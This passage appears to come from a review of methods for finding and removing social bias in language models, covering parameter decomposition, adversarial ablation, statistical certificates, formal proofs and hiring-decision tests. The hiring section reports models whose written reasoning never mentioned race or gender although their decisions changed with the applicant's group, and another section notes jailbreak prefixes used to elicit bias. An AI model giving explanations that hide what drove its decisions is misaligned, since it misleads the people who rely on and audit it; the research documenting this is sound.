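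If switching off latents did less damage than switching off neurons at the same position, the choice of unit would explain the disagreement. If switching off either did little damage at the profession but a lot at the last word, the choice of position would explain it. Heavy damage in every case would support Veloso and Schütze, although a better way of choosing what to switch off might still remove the stereotype and keep knowledge of gender.

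## Can a model's weights be split into the steps of its computation?

Tracing a bias through neurons, attention heads or latents works only as well as those parts match the steps of the model's computation, and they may not match at all. Parameter decomposition is a way to try to find better parts by splitting each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, so that the model needs only a few of them to process any one word. If one piece carried the stereotype that nurses are female and another the fact that princesses are female, a developer could delete the first and keep the second.

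*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more practical method, SPD. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun and colleagues) used the successor method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), on the princess prompt.

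### Splitting a matrix

The pieces are matrices of rank one, which means that each can be written as uvᵀ for two lists of numbers u and v. Applied to an activation x, such a matrix gives

(uvᵀ)x = (v·x)u

It measures how far x points along v and outputs that multiple of u. VPD writes every weight matrix W as a sum of these pieces, called subcomponents, plus a remainder Δ that training keeps small:

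W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

The same matrix can be written as a sum in many different ways. Suppose a model computes its preference for "she" as 3f + s, where f is 1 after a word that is female by definition, such as "princess", and s is 1 after a stereotyped word, such as "nurse". The weight matrix is then the single row (3, 1). The table compares three ways to split this matrix, on a dataset that contains "princess" once and "nurse" once.

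| Subcomponents | Needed for "princess" | Needed for "nurse" | Importance penalty | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.17 |
| (3, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 0) and (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4.17 |

The importance penalty adds up how many subcomponents the model needs on each word. It is higher for the last split but the same for the first two, even though only the second separates the stereotype from the fact. The frequency penalty is lower for the second split than for the first. A subcomponent that the model needs n times adds n·log₂(1 + n) to this penalty, so one that it needs twice adds more than two that it needs once each.

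### Deciding which pieces an answer needs

A subcomponent is causally important at a given word if switching it off would change the model's output. Testing every subcomponent at every word would take far too long, so Braun and colleagues train a second network to predict the result. This network gives each subcomponent at each word a value g between 0 (it can be switched off) and 1 (it must stay on).

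The second network takes the whole text as input because the same word can matter more in one position than in another. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", where the second "bank" probably matters more for what follows "manager". A network that received only one position at a time would have to give both occurrences the same importance. The paper warns that importance in this sense is not truly causal, because the effect of an ablation depends on how the parts of the model interact.

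To check the predictions, training multiplies each subcomponent by a number m:

m = g + (1 − g)r

Here r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, then m is 1 whatever r is, and the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, then m equals r, so the subcomponent can be fully on, fully off or in between. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0. For any values of r, the altered model should give nearly the same next-word probabilities as the original, and the KL divergence measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

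Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

- the KL divergence when r is random
- the KL divergence when an adversary chooses r to do as much damage as possible
- the importance penalty, which adds up |g|ᵖ over all subcomponents and positions
- the frequency penalty
- the size of the remainder Δ

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. As it falls, the importance penalty gets closer to a count of the subcomponents with g above zero.

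### Why the unneeded pieces must be removable in any combination

Braun and colleagues show with a counterexample that a bad decomposition could pass a simpler test, which switches off all the unneeded components at once and checks that the output stays the same. In the counterexample, each text in the training data has its own component that reproduces the model's output on that text. The component has an importance of 1 on its own text and 0 on all others. One last component, with an importance of 0 everywhere, makes the components add up to the model's weights.

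This decomposition would pass the simple test perfectly with only one component per text. But it is a lookup table that can be built without examining the inside of the model, and it would be useless on a new text. It fails VPD's stricter test because, on any given text, the components for all the other texts may be partly on, which would ruin the output.

VPD's stricter test also detects subcomponents that cancel each other out. If one subcomponent adds 2 to the preference for "she" and another subtracts 2, switching off both changes nothing, so the simple test could count both as unneeded. A developer who then deleted only one would create a bias or make one worse. VPD's test counts both as needed because removing either one alone changes the answer.

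If a decomposition passes the test, explanations of different prompts can also be combined. For example, a model that keeps the subcomponents needed for a sentence about a nurse and those needed for a sentence about a princess will still give the original answers to both.

Random values of r are not enough to enforce all this. Suppose 50 unneeded subcomponents each add 0.1 to the preference for "she" and 50 others each subtract 0.1. Random values of r will usually shift the total by less than 0.6, but an adversary can switch off all the ones that subtract and shift the total by 5. After Braun and colleagues trained without an adversary, they found values of r that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

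But an adversary with unlimited freedom would reject decompositions that seem reasonable. A network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, and the inactive ones each add a little noise that normally averages out. The 100 small contributions in the example above might be noise of this kind. When they evaluate a decomposition, Braun and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts, so that it can exploit only faults that recur across texts. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough, but they suggest asking which ablations someone would realistically perform on the model, and on which inputs.

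### A small language model in ten thousand pieces

Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They left out the word embeddings and the final matrix that produces the scores, and report that the part they decomposed has 28 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were still in use at the end of training. On average, the model needed 205 subcomponents at each word position, or about 2% of those still in use.

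The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on its subcomponents. The last column shows how far through training the original model was when its errors were equally large.

| Version of the model | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
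| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

So the 205 or so subcomponents recover most of what the model does, but they lose the refinements it learned in the last seven eighths of its training. A weak stereotype could be among the things they lose.

Braun and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. With the same number of active parts, VPD damaged the model's predictions less. But the comparison favoured VPD because VPD is trained on the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally learn to match each layer's activations. When they trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer did better. One set of transcoders raised the prediction loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

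Those transcoders did well only under their training conditions, in which they received each layer's original input. When versions trained this way instead received the output of the transcoders in earlier layers, they raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every arrangement the researchers tried. This is good evidence that VPD's subcomponents are parts of the model's own computation and not a substitute that happens to produce the same output. VPD also used about the same number of subcomponents when eight times as many were available, while the transcoders used more latents as more became available.

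Like SAEs, VPD gives partly different results from different random starting points, and its results varied more than those of transcoders trained in the usual way. When Braun and colleagues matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions v, 0.48 for the directions u, and 0.28 when the two were matched together. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.61 or 0.81, depending on the type, while those trained on the final output scored 0.35 to 0.44. The researchers doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. If they are right, a statement such as "subcomponent 281 carries femaleness" describes one decomposition of the model among several that may be equally good.

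### "The princess lost her crown"

Braun and colleagues wanted to find out how the model arrives at its probability of 0.586 for "her" after "The princess lost". They kept the subcomponents fixed and fitted new importance values for this prompt alone, requiring only that the model still predict "her" at this position. They did this once with an adversary and once without.

Six subcomponents were enough without an adversary, but it took 150 with one. The table shows the probability of "her" when either set is kept and the rest are ablated in different ways.

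| What happens to the other subcomponents | 6 kept | 150 kept |
|---|---|---|
| All switched off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Scaled down at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Scaled down by an adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six form two pathways, the strongest two among the 150. One starts at "princess", where two subcomponents in the first layer's feed-forward block respond to the word. Attention in the last layer carries the result to "lost", where it raises the score for "her". In the larger graph, this attention step relies on subcomponents that are active on almost every word, so it seems to be a general mechanism for attending to the previous word. Removing the final subcomponent in this pathway from the full model changes its top prediction to "his".

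The other pathway starts at "lost". Two subcomponents in the third layer's feed-forward block respond mainly to verbs and make a pronoun such as "her" more likely, while the first pathway supplies the pronoun's gender.

One subcomponent of the first pathway is active on female names and on sentences about women, but also in a range of unrelated contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones. Deleting it to change how the model handles gender could also affect its behavior in those contexts.

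For "The prince lost", the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The graph found with an adversary has 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the princess graph's 150 at the same positions. Without an adversary, six subcomponents are again enough. Four of them carry information from "prince", and these are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When Braun and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only these six subcomponents, the model predicted "his".

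They take this as a sign that the model predicts "his" by default, unless something in the text indicates a woman. The switch to "his" after a single ablation on the princess prompt also suggests this. Two prompts are not much evidence, but such a default would itself be a bias, similar to the general preference for "he" that Limisiewicz and colleagues measured with the coefficient b.

### Enough for the answer, but not all that produces it

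With only six subcomponents switched on, the model predicts "her" more confidently than the whole model does, which is a reason for suspicion. The whole model also contains pathways that favour other words and subcomponents that suppress those pathways, and switching off everything but the six removes both.

A test that keeps some subcomponents and switches off the rest can match the whole model's answer even when that answer also depends on the ones switched off. Suppose subcomponent A adds 3 to the preference for "her", B subtracts 4, and C adds 4. The whole model's preference is 3, and A alone also gives 3, so a test that keeps only A would find a perfect match. But removing only C lowers the preference to −1, and the model predicts something else.

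A second case study shows the problem with evidence beyond the adversary's results. Given an opening angle bracket followed by "u, v", the model assigns the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. When Braun and colleagues removed the second layer's attention output at the last position from the full model, the probability fell to 0.015. They then removed the same subcomponents from the graph they had traced. With everything outside the graph switched off, the closing bracket kept a probability of about 1, as if that attention layer did not matter. When an adversary controlled what was outside the graph, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the result in the full model.

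Braun and colleagues conclude that many circuits in the literature are probably incomplete, since most methods for finding them use no adversary. The six subcomponents for the princess prompt identify the main route by which gender reaches the pronoun, and they also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they are a poor basis for predicting what the model will do after an edit elsewhere. Even the 150 subcomponents are incomplete, because an adversary limited to four steps of search lowered the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443.

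### Editing the pieces by hand

If subcomponents are real steps in the computation, changing one should have a predictable effect. Braun and colleagues tested this on emoticons. They found a subcomponent in the third layer that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, and hardly active on colons elsewhere. They left its v alone and replaced its u, so that the subcomponent became

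−α(o/‖o‖)vᵀ

where o is the direction that raises the score for the letter "o" and α sets the strength. The minus sign is there because v·x is negative on emoticons. The edited model completed emoticons as surprised faces.

For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which adjust a model by adding a small trainable matrix to a frozen one. The training goal was to predict "o" in the same places and leave other predictions unchanged. Adapters trained on 10 examples caused less unwanted change than the manual edit in text around emoticons, but more in general text. Adapters trained on 947 examples caused less unwanted change than the manual edit in both.

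The manual edit needed no training examples, although the decomposition it relied on required a lot of text. The researchers also used the emoticon subcomponent from that decomposition to find training examples for the adapters. Braun and colleagues describe the edit as a first attempt on a task they picked because it looked easy.

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a follow-up post from Goodfire, comes closest to removing a behaviour in this way. The author tried to destroy the same model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. The first attempt trained multipliers for 16 subcomponents related to German, but this often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian too. Most of the 16 had labels about foreign languages in general. The author then kept only the subcomponent whose label mentioned German alone, and trained its multiplier, a single number.

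In the more successful runs, the multiplier became negative, so the subcomponent worked against German. Training on four German tokens was enough to reduce performance on German to chance with little damage to English, while LoRA adapters needed 32 tokens. Performance on French and Spanish hardly dropped, but performance on Italian did, and closer inspection suggested that the subcomponent was not purely German.

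The post admits that the comparison is "cheating" in a sense, because the decomposition had already used plenty of German text. It doesn't test whether an SAE would have done as well. The goal was also easier than debiasing. Any large enough change in the right direction will destroy a skill, but making "he" and "she" equally likely after "nurse" requires a change of the right size that also keeps "she" more likely after "princess".

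### Where the account gives out

The decomposition is robust to a weak adversary but not to a strong one. The table shows how much the model's predictions changed as the adversary took more steps to search for damaging ablations.

| Steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 entries in its vocabulary the same probability could score at most log 50,277, or about 10.8. After 160 steps, the altered model is far worse than this uniform model, even though the adversary changed only what the decomposition had marked as unneeded. Some of this may be the harmless noise described earlier. Braun and colleagues nevertheless think a better decomposition could be substantially more robust.

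The graphs for the princess and the prince are also only partial explanations. In these attribution graphs, each line is an estimate of how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on one prompt, found by multiplying a gradient by the first subcomponent's activation and its importance. Nobody could calculate the model's answer from such a graph, because the lines don't specify how a subcomponent would respond to a different input. Specifying this would require explaining what happens at the neurons and attention heads between the subcomponents, which Braun and colleagues have only begun to study.

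Parameter decomposition depends on its training data, as SAEs do, although its proponents criticise SAEs for this. The subcomponents and the remainder add up to the model's weights whatever the input, but how training divides the weights, and which pieces it treats as needed, depends on the text used. The network that predicts each subcomponent's importance is also a black box, and its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. As with SAEs, the results may be especially unreliable for groups that the training text seldom mentions.

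A commenter on the announcement by Braun and colleagues raised the related worry that the method looks for pieces the model needs only occasionally, while the most important computations may run on nearly every word. One of the researchers replied that VPD had isolated two subcomponents of this constantly active kind, which together make the model attend to recent words. The model needs one on 97% of positions and the other on nearly 100%. The researcher conceded that several constantly active circuits in one layer would be hard to tell apart. If the model does treat "his" as a default, that default could be a constantly active circuit.

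### Larger models, and bias

The evidence so far is less encouraging than the view of Braun and colleagues, who consider the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three larger models and compared it with their own method, ASPD. ASPD pairs every rank-one piece with a feature of the activations, so that the two switch on together. It learns to reproduce the matrix's output, not the model's final predictions.

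The researchers measured interpretability by giving a language model five texts, four that activated one piece and one that activated a different piece, and asking it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. To measure the precision of editing, they chose a latent from a separate SAE, deleted the pieces that affected it most, and compared the change in that latent with the change in all others. A score of 1 means that deleting random pieces would be just as precise.

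| Test | Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out | VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Odd one out | ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Precision of edits | VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Precision of edits | ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

By these measures VPD failed on the two larger models. Ignoring low importance values had helped in the 67-million-parameter model but didn't fix the failures in the larger ones. These results may understate what VPD can do, though. Cao and colleagues gave VPD's penalties the same weights in all three models, although Braun and colleagues advise adjusting some of them for each new model. Judging edits by SAE latents also suits a method built around activation features. And ASPD drops the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, so its pieces may be easy to interpret and edit without meeting that requirement, which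 VPD was designed to meet.

The compute required is another obstacle. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce it by recovering only the parts of the weights that process chosen inputs and letting one large component handle everything else. This would suit research on bias, where the relevant prompts are often known in advance.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attempt to debias a model by parameter decomposition. *Dual Debiasing* also edits weights, but it chooses what to remove based on a statistical link with gender. The princess case concerns factual gender, so it doesn't directly show how a model arrives at "she" after "nurse".

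A first experiment could trace "The nurse lost" in the same model and compare the result with the princess graph. If both predictions depend on the same subcomponent in the last layer, deleting it would also change the pronoun after "princess", much as ablating shared neurons did in GKnow. A better target would be a subcomponent in an earlier layer that the model needs for "nurse" but not for "princess". Even then, if "his" is the default, deleting that subcomponent might make "his" the more likely pronoun for the nurse instead of making the two pronouns equally likely.

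## How can anyone test or prove that a bias is gone?

After deleting a latent, projecting out a direction or editing a subcomponent, a developer still has to find out how the altered model behaves. Developers can't try every prompt, but they can test a random sample and calculate how common biased answers could still be, or try to use the model's weights to prove something about its behavior on every input.

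### What a thousand unbiased answers guarantee

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 prompts at random from a large collection and finds no biased answers. If the true rate of biased answers in the collection is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If a model's true rate of biased answers were about 0.3%, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 test prompts would be 5%, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. So if a test of that size finds no biased answers, developers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 0.3%. This means that if they used the method on many models, the bound would be below the true rate at most 5% of the time. When none of n answers is biased, the bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000 prompts.

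*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which also works when some of the answers are bad. It splits the 5% risk of error between a lower and an upper bound, which makes the upper bound slightly higher. With no biased answers in 1,000, the upper bound is 1 − 0.025^(1/1000), or about 0.37%.

Both bounds limit only the average rate of biased answers across the collection. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is about a midwife, and the model always gives a biased answer to those. A sample of 1,000 would contain no such prompt 90% of the time. The bound of 0.3% would be correct, since the overall rate is only 0.01%, but every answer about a midwife would be biased. Neither bound guarantees anything about prompts outside the collection. The edits that Chandna and colleagues tested could work very differently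 on two prompts that meant almost the same thing.

The prompts also have to be independent. A developer could write ten templates and fill each one with 100 names. If the model's answer depends only on the template, these 1,000 prompts amount to only ten observations, and ten unbiased answers give an upper bound of 26%. Prompts that the developer used to choose what to delete don't count either.

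The model's settings also matter. Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to the same prompt at two temperatures (a higher temperature makes the model's choice of words more random). They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0, so a certificate for one temperature doesn't cover another.

### Certificates for gender and race

In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of sampling to bias. They start with prompts that differ only in a demographic word, for instance two requests to complete the same sentence about a profession, one for a man and one for a woman. They put the same random text in front of both prompts, and an automatic detector judges whether the model's answers treat the groups differently. After 50 such trials, they calculate a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of unbiased answers.

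The random text came from several sources, including meaningless strings of tokens and a mixture of jailbreaks, which are instructions written to get around a model's safety training. The table shows results for gender on 250 sentences about professions, for models current in 2024. The first column of figures is the share of unbiased answers with no added text, and the other two are average lower and upper bounds.

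| Model | No added text | Random tokens | Mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |

Mistral 7B had a perfect score on the ordinary prompts and the worst score with jailbreaks, so the ordinary test did not show how easily people could make it produce biased answers. This matters for a company with a public chatbot, but may not for one whose staff write all the prompts.

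With 50 samples, the lower bound can't exceed 0.025^(1/50), or about 93%, even for a model that never gives a biased answer. So the best results in the table are compatible with up to about 7% of answers being biased. Each certificate covers only one sentence about a profession. With 250 certificates at 95% confidence, about a dozen could be wrong.

The guarantee also depends on the detector, which agreed with human judges in 76% of cases on these sentences. If a detector missed half of all biased answers, the bound from 1,000 clean results would double to 0.6%. Some models did well partly because they refused to answer, and the detector counted refusals as unbiased. Chaudhary and colleagues deliberately leave out prompts where gender is relevant to the answer, so these certificates, like the benchmarks that fail to detect lost knowledge, would not show that a model had lost the information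 that a princess is female.

*Compared to What?* (2026) points out another weakness in comparing prompts that differ in one demographic word. Models also change their answers when someone merely rephrases a prompt, yet researchers usually attribute any difference between the answers to the demographic word. The paper proposes using paraphrases as a baseline. If changing "he" to "she" alters 4% of a model's decisions and a harmless rewording also alters 4%, the model is unstable but not necessarily sexist. If the changes consistently favoured one group, that would still be evidence of bias, because random instability should favour each group about equally often.

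Nazeri and colleagues also found a way to prove a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt, with no risk of statistical error. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's words gives the probability of the whole answer. If a search finds two harmful answers with probabilities of 0.2% and 0.1%, the model must give harmful answers to that prompt at least 0.3% of the time. To find such answers, they push the model's activations along a direction that separates harmful from harmless answers, but they calculate the probabilities with the original model. The lower bound is therefore valid even if the direction, which comes from the statistics of activations, is poor.

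This method can show that a bias remains but can't prove that it is gone. It also works better for detecting openly insulting answers than unequal treatment, which someone can see only by comparing the answers for different groups.

### Proofs from the weights

A developer can easily prove that a bias is gone for a short list of prompts. The model calculates its next-word probabilities exactly, so the developer could run all 2,873 of Vig and colleagues' prompts and check that "he" and "she" are about equally likely after each. Checking every possible text of ten tokens is impossible, because a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries allows around 10⁴⁷ of them.

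*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies whether understanding a model can replace most of these runs. The researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer with a single attention head, 32-entry activations and no feed-forward block. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so the researchers could also run every input and find the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

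The weights show that the models pay much more attention to larger numbers. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4. The attention head then copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest one dominates the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This explanation shortens the proof. For the input (5, 20, 63, 12), the model must output 63, the largest number. The researchers prove that it will if it gives the right answer on every simpler sequence built from the largest number, the last number and at most one other, such as (5, 5, 63, 12) and (20, 20, 63, 12). This works because attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 5s and 20s can't mislead the model more than the worse of the two does alone. The proof then needs to cover only these simpler sequences. An even shorter proof groups all the numbers well below the largest one and assumes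 the model always faces the most misleading of them.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Check the simpler sequences | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Also lump small numbers together | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because they have to use the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't specify. Adversarial ablation is similar, but it tries only some values of the unexplained parts, whereas a proof must cover every possible value.

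Worst-case assumptions can be far too pessimistic. Suppose two parts of a model contribute y and −y to its score for the right answer, where y is 0 or 10, so they always add up to 0. A proof that bounds each part separately has to assume 0 from the first and −10 from the second, although both can't happen at once. Adding the two parts before looking for the worst case avoids this, but someone has to know which parts to add. Gross and colleagues used a similar trick in the shortest proof in the table. Without it, the guaranteed accuracy drops from 70.2% to 34.9% for about the same amount of computation.

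Proofs also gave tighter bounds for models that matched the explanation more closely. The tightness of a bound can therefore measure how faithful an explanation is to the model, and an incomplete explanation can't get a tight bound by luck. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of how a model works, however researchers arrived at it.

The paper's template for a proof allows any precisely defined score, so in principle it could cover how much a model favors "he" over "she" after a profession. But the paper's proofs concern only accuracy at finding the largest number. Extending them to language models is hard because small unexplained errors add up. When the researchers approximated each of the attention head's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

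### What has followed since 2024

Gross and colleagues had to write their proof strategies by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to derive a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of latents. The proof limits how far the reconstruction can drift from the model's real activations, layer by layer:

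error after a layer ≤ K · (error before the layer) + (new error in the layer)

K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two activations. If K were 2 in every layer, the bound on an early error would grow a billionfold over 30 layers, even if real errors mostly cancelled. The researchers tried the approach on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. They got a meaningful bound for individual feed-forward blocks but not for the whole model.

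Much of the new error comes from several latents acting on the same neuron at once. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty that concentrates each neuron's input on one latent. When they kept only the strongest latent at each neuron, an ordinary crosscoder retained 10% of its performance in the layer they examined, and one trained with a moderate penalty retained 63%. Stronger penalties made the full reconstruction worse.

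Other researchers prove narrower statements. *BlockCert* (2025) proposes certificates for individual blocks of a transformer and a way to combine them into a certificate for the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies that statements about attention hold for all small changes to one input, for instance that a head keeps attending to the same few words.

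Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply formal verification to SAEs. They replace words in a sentence with synonyms and calculate an upper bound on the SAE's reconstruction error for any activation in the region these variants span. In GPT-2, both the bounds and the errors they found by searching grew in later layers, so the verification method's tendency to overestimate error can't fully explain the increase.

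Even replacing one word with a synonym changed which latents were most active. In GPT-2's worst layer, only eight or nine of the top 20 typically stayed the same, compared with about 15 in Gemma 2 2B. A latent that a developer switches off to reduce bias in one wording may therefore not be among the active ones in another. Retraining one of the GPT-2 SAEs to make it easier to verify reduced the upper limit on its error by about 90%, but the researchers could still guarantee only that at least two or three of the top 20 latents would stay the same. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next word changed for 21% of the single-synonym replacements.

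Ladner and Althoff checked each layer separately because their tools can't yet follow a set of inputs through a whole language model. None of these proofs is about bias. For models that people use, evidence that a bias is gone still comes from testing their answers, and the choice of prompts can change the result.

### Hiring decisions with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview job applicants. The applications were identical except for names or other signs of race and gender. Each prompt included one of four instructions to avoid bias, such as a reminder of the laws against discrimination.

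These instructions prevented bias in simple prompts, but not when the prompts included details that a real employer might add, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the company was Meta. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. Removing all the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

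Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the gap in this setting, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's group changed. Someone who checked only the simple prompts, or only read the model's explanations, would have concluded there was no bias.

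Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. For each layer, they computed the average activation for texts about each of two groups, divided the difference by the standard deviation of each entry, and scaled the result to length 1. With u as the resulting direction, the edit is

v_new = v − (v·u − b)u

The edit moves every activation v to b, the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. The researchers applied it for race and gender at once, in every layer and at every word.

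This is a data-derived method, since it doesn't use later layers to choose u. It doesn't even guarantee linear guardedness. For example, if the groups' averages differ by (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, then u points along (1, 0.5). After the edit, the averages still differ by (−0.2, 0.4), so a linear probe could still tell the groups apart.

Still, the edit worked much better than instructions alone. In the realistic settings, it reduced every gap to below 2.5 points, and usually to below 1. The directions came from short artificial texts, but the edit also worked on real résumés, which many of the tests used. It even worked on a signal of race that the artificial texts did not use. When résumés had no names but mentioned membership of an alumni group, models favoured applicants from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown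 and Emory. The edit greatly reduced this gap too.

On a broad test of knowledge, the edit lowered Mistral Small's score by 0.1 points, Gemma 2 27B's by 0.5, and two Gemma 3 models' by 1.1 and 3.7. Setting the component along u to zero instead of the midpoint severely damaged the Gemma 3 models. The researchers didn't test whether the edited models kept their knowledge of factual gender.

Karvonen and Marks contrast their result with that of Nguyen and Tan, who used a computation-tracking method called distributed alignment search. It cut racial bias by about half and transferred poorly to new prompt templates. This is some evidence for the data-derived method, but the two studies used different models and tasks. Data-derived methods don't always transfer either. When Ahsan and Wallace switched off latents for race, the models' judgements about realistic medical notes hardly changed.

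The comparison has other limits. The edited models received the anti-bias instructions too, so it isn't clear how well the edit would work alone. The gap in interview rates is an average, so opposite biases can cancel out. If race decided ten applications, five in favour of Black applicants and five in favour of white ones, the gap would be zero. The prompts had no detailed job descriptions and covered only two races and two genders. Another realistic detail might bring the bias back, as company descriptions did for the models that relied on instructions.

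### A test that never mentions race

Removing information about race helped in these hiring decisions, but *Aligned but Blind* describes a case where adding it helped. In explicit prompts, the researchers asked Llama 3 70B whether it agreed with a stereotype, such as a link between "black" and "revolver". In implicit prompts, they asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". Ideally, the model would reject the explicit stereotypes (a score of 0%) and pair the words at random (a score of 50%).

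| Share of biased answers | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% |

A developer who ran only the explicit test would have concluded that alignment had removed most of the bias. When the implicit prompts used names associated with Black and white people instead of colour words, the aligned model's score fell to 38.5%, below the 50% expected by chance. The problem arose only when the prompt didn't make clear that it was about race.

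If the model fails to recognise race in these prompts, making it recognise race should reduce the bias. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, inserting the activations for "black" and "white" from the text "Race: black and white" into the implicit prompts lowered the share of biased answers from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training the early layers on 431 examples in which the two words referred to race lowered it to 42.3%. The same training reduced agreement with explicit stereotypes from 61.1% to 11.5%. Training all the layers reduced this agreement to 0.5%, but the model then failed to give a clear answer 16.8% of the time, compared with 3.7% when only the early layers were trained.

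One could reasonably object to calling these pairings racial bias, because the aligned model may be reading "black" as a colour and repeating an old association between darkness and danger. Prompts that explicitly mentioned colour produced almost the same score, 93.6%. The researchers count an answer as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it to be about race, whatever the speaker meant. Under a stricter definition, the rise from 64.1% to 91.4% would be weaker evidence that alignment makes a model more racist.

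The intervention results still matter for debiasing because an edit that removes information about race throughout a model might also keep its safeguards from activating when they should. The edited model could then pass a hiring test but fail a word-association test. Karvonen and Marks didn't try their edit on word associations. Testing an edited model on both kinds of prompt would show whether this happens.

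### Bias triggered by writing style

All the tests so far signal a person's group through a name, a word or a college. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested whether models respond differently to the way women and men tend to write. Earlier linguistic research found that women more often use hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), words like "we" and "our", and expressive adjectives such as "lovely". Van Koevering and Field took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 write two versions of each, one with these features and one without.

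Across four models, the prompt versions with features associated with women generally got plainer and less formal replies. The differences were clearest for emails and job applications. The evidence for resignation letters is weak because only 27 prompts requested them. Human judges found that 57 of 60 rewritten prompts still asked for the same thing as the original, but they rated the rewrites somewhat less realistic than genuine prompts.

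The researchers also told GPT-4 to sign each text with a name common among women or among men. The name had virtually no effect on the replies, but writing style still did. A test that varied only names would have missed this gender bias. A sampling certificate would also have missed it, even with a million prompts, if names were the only sign of gender in them.

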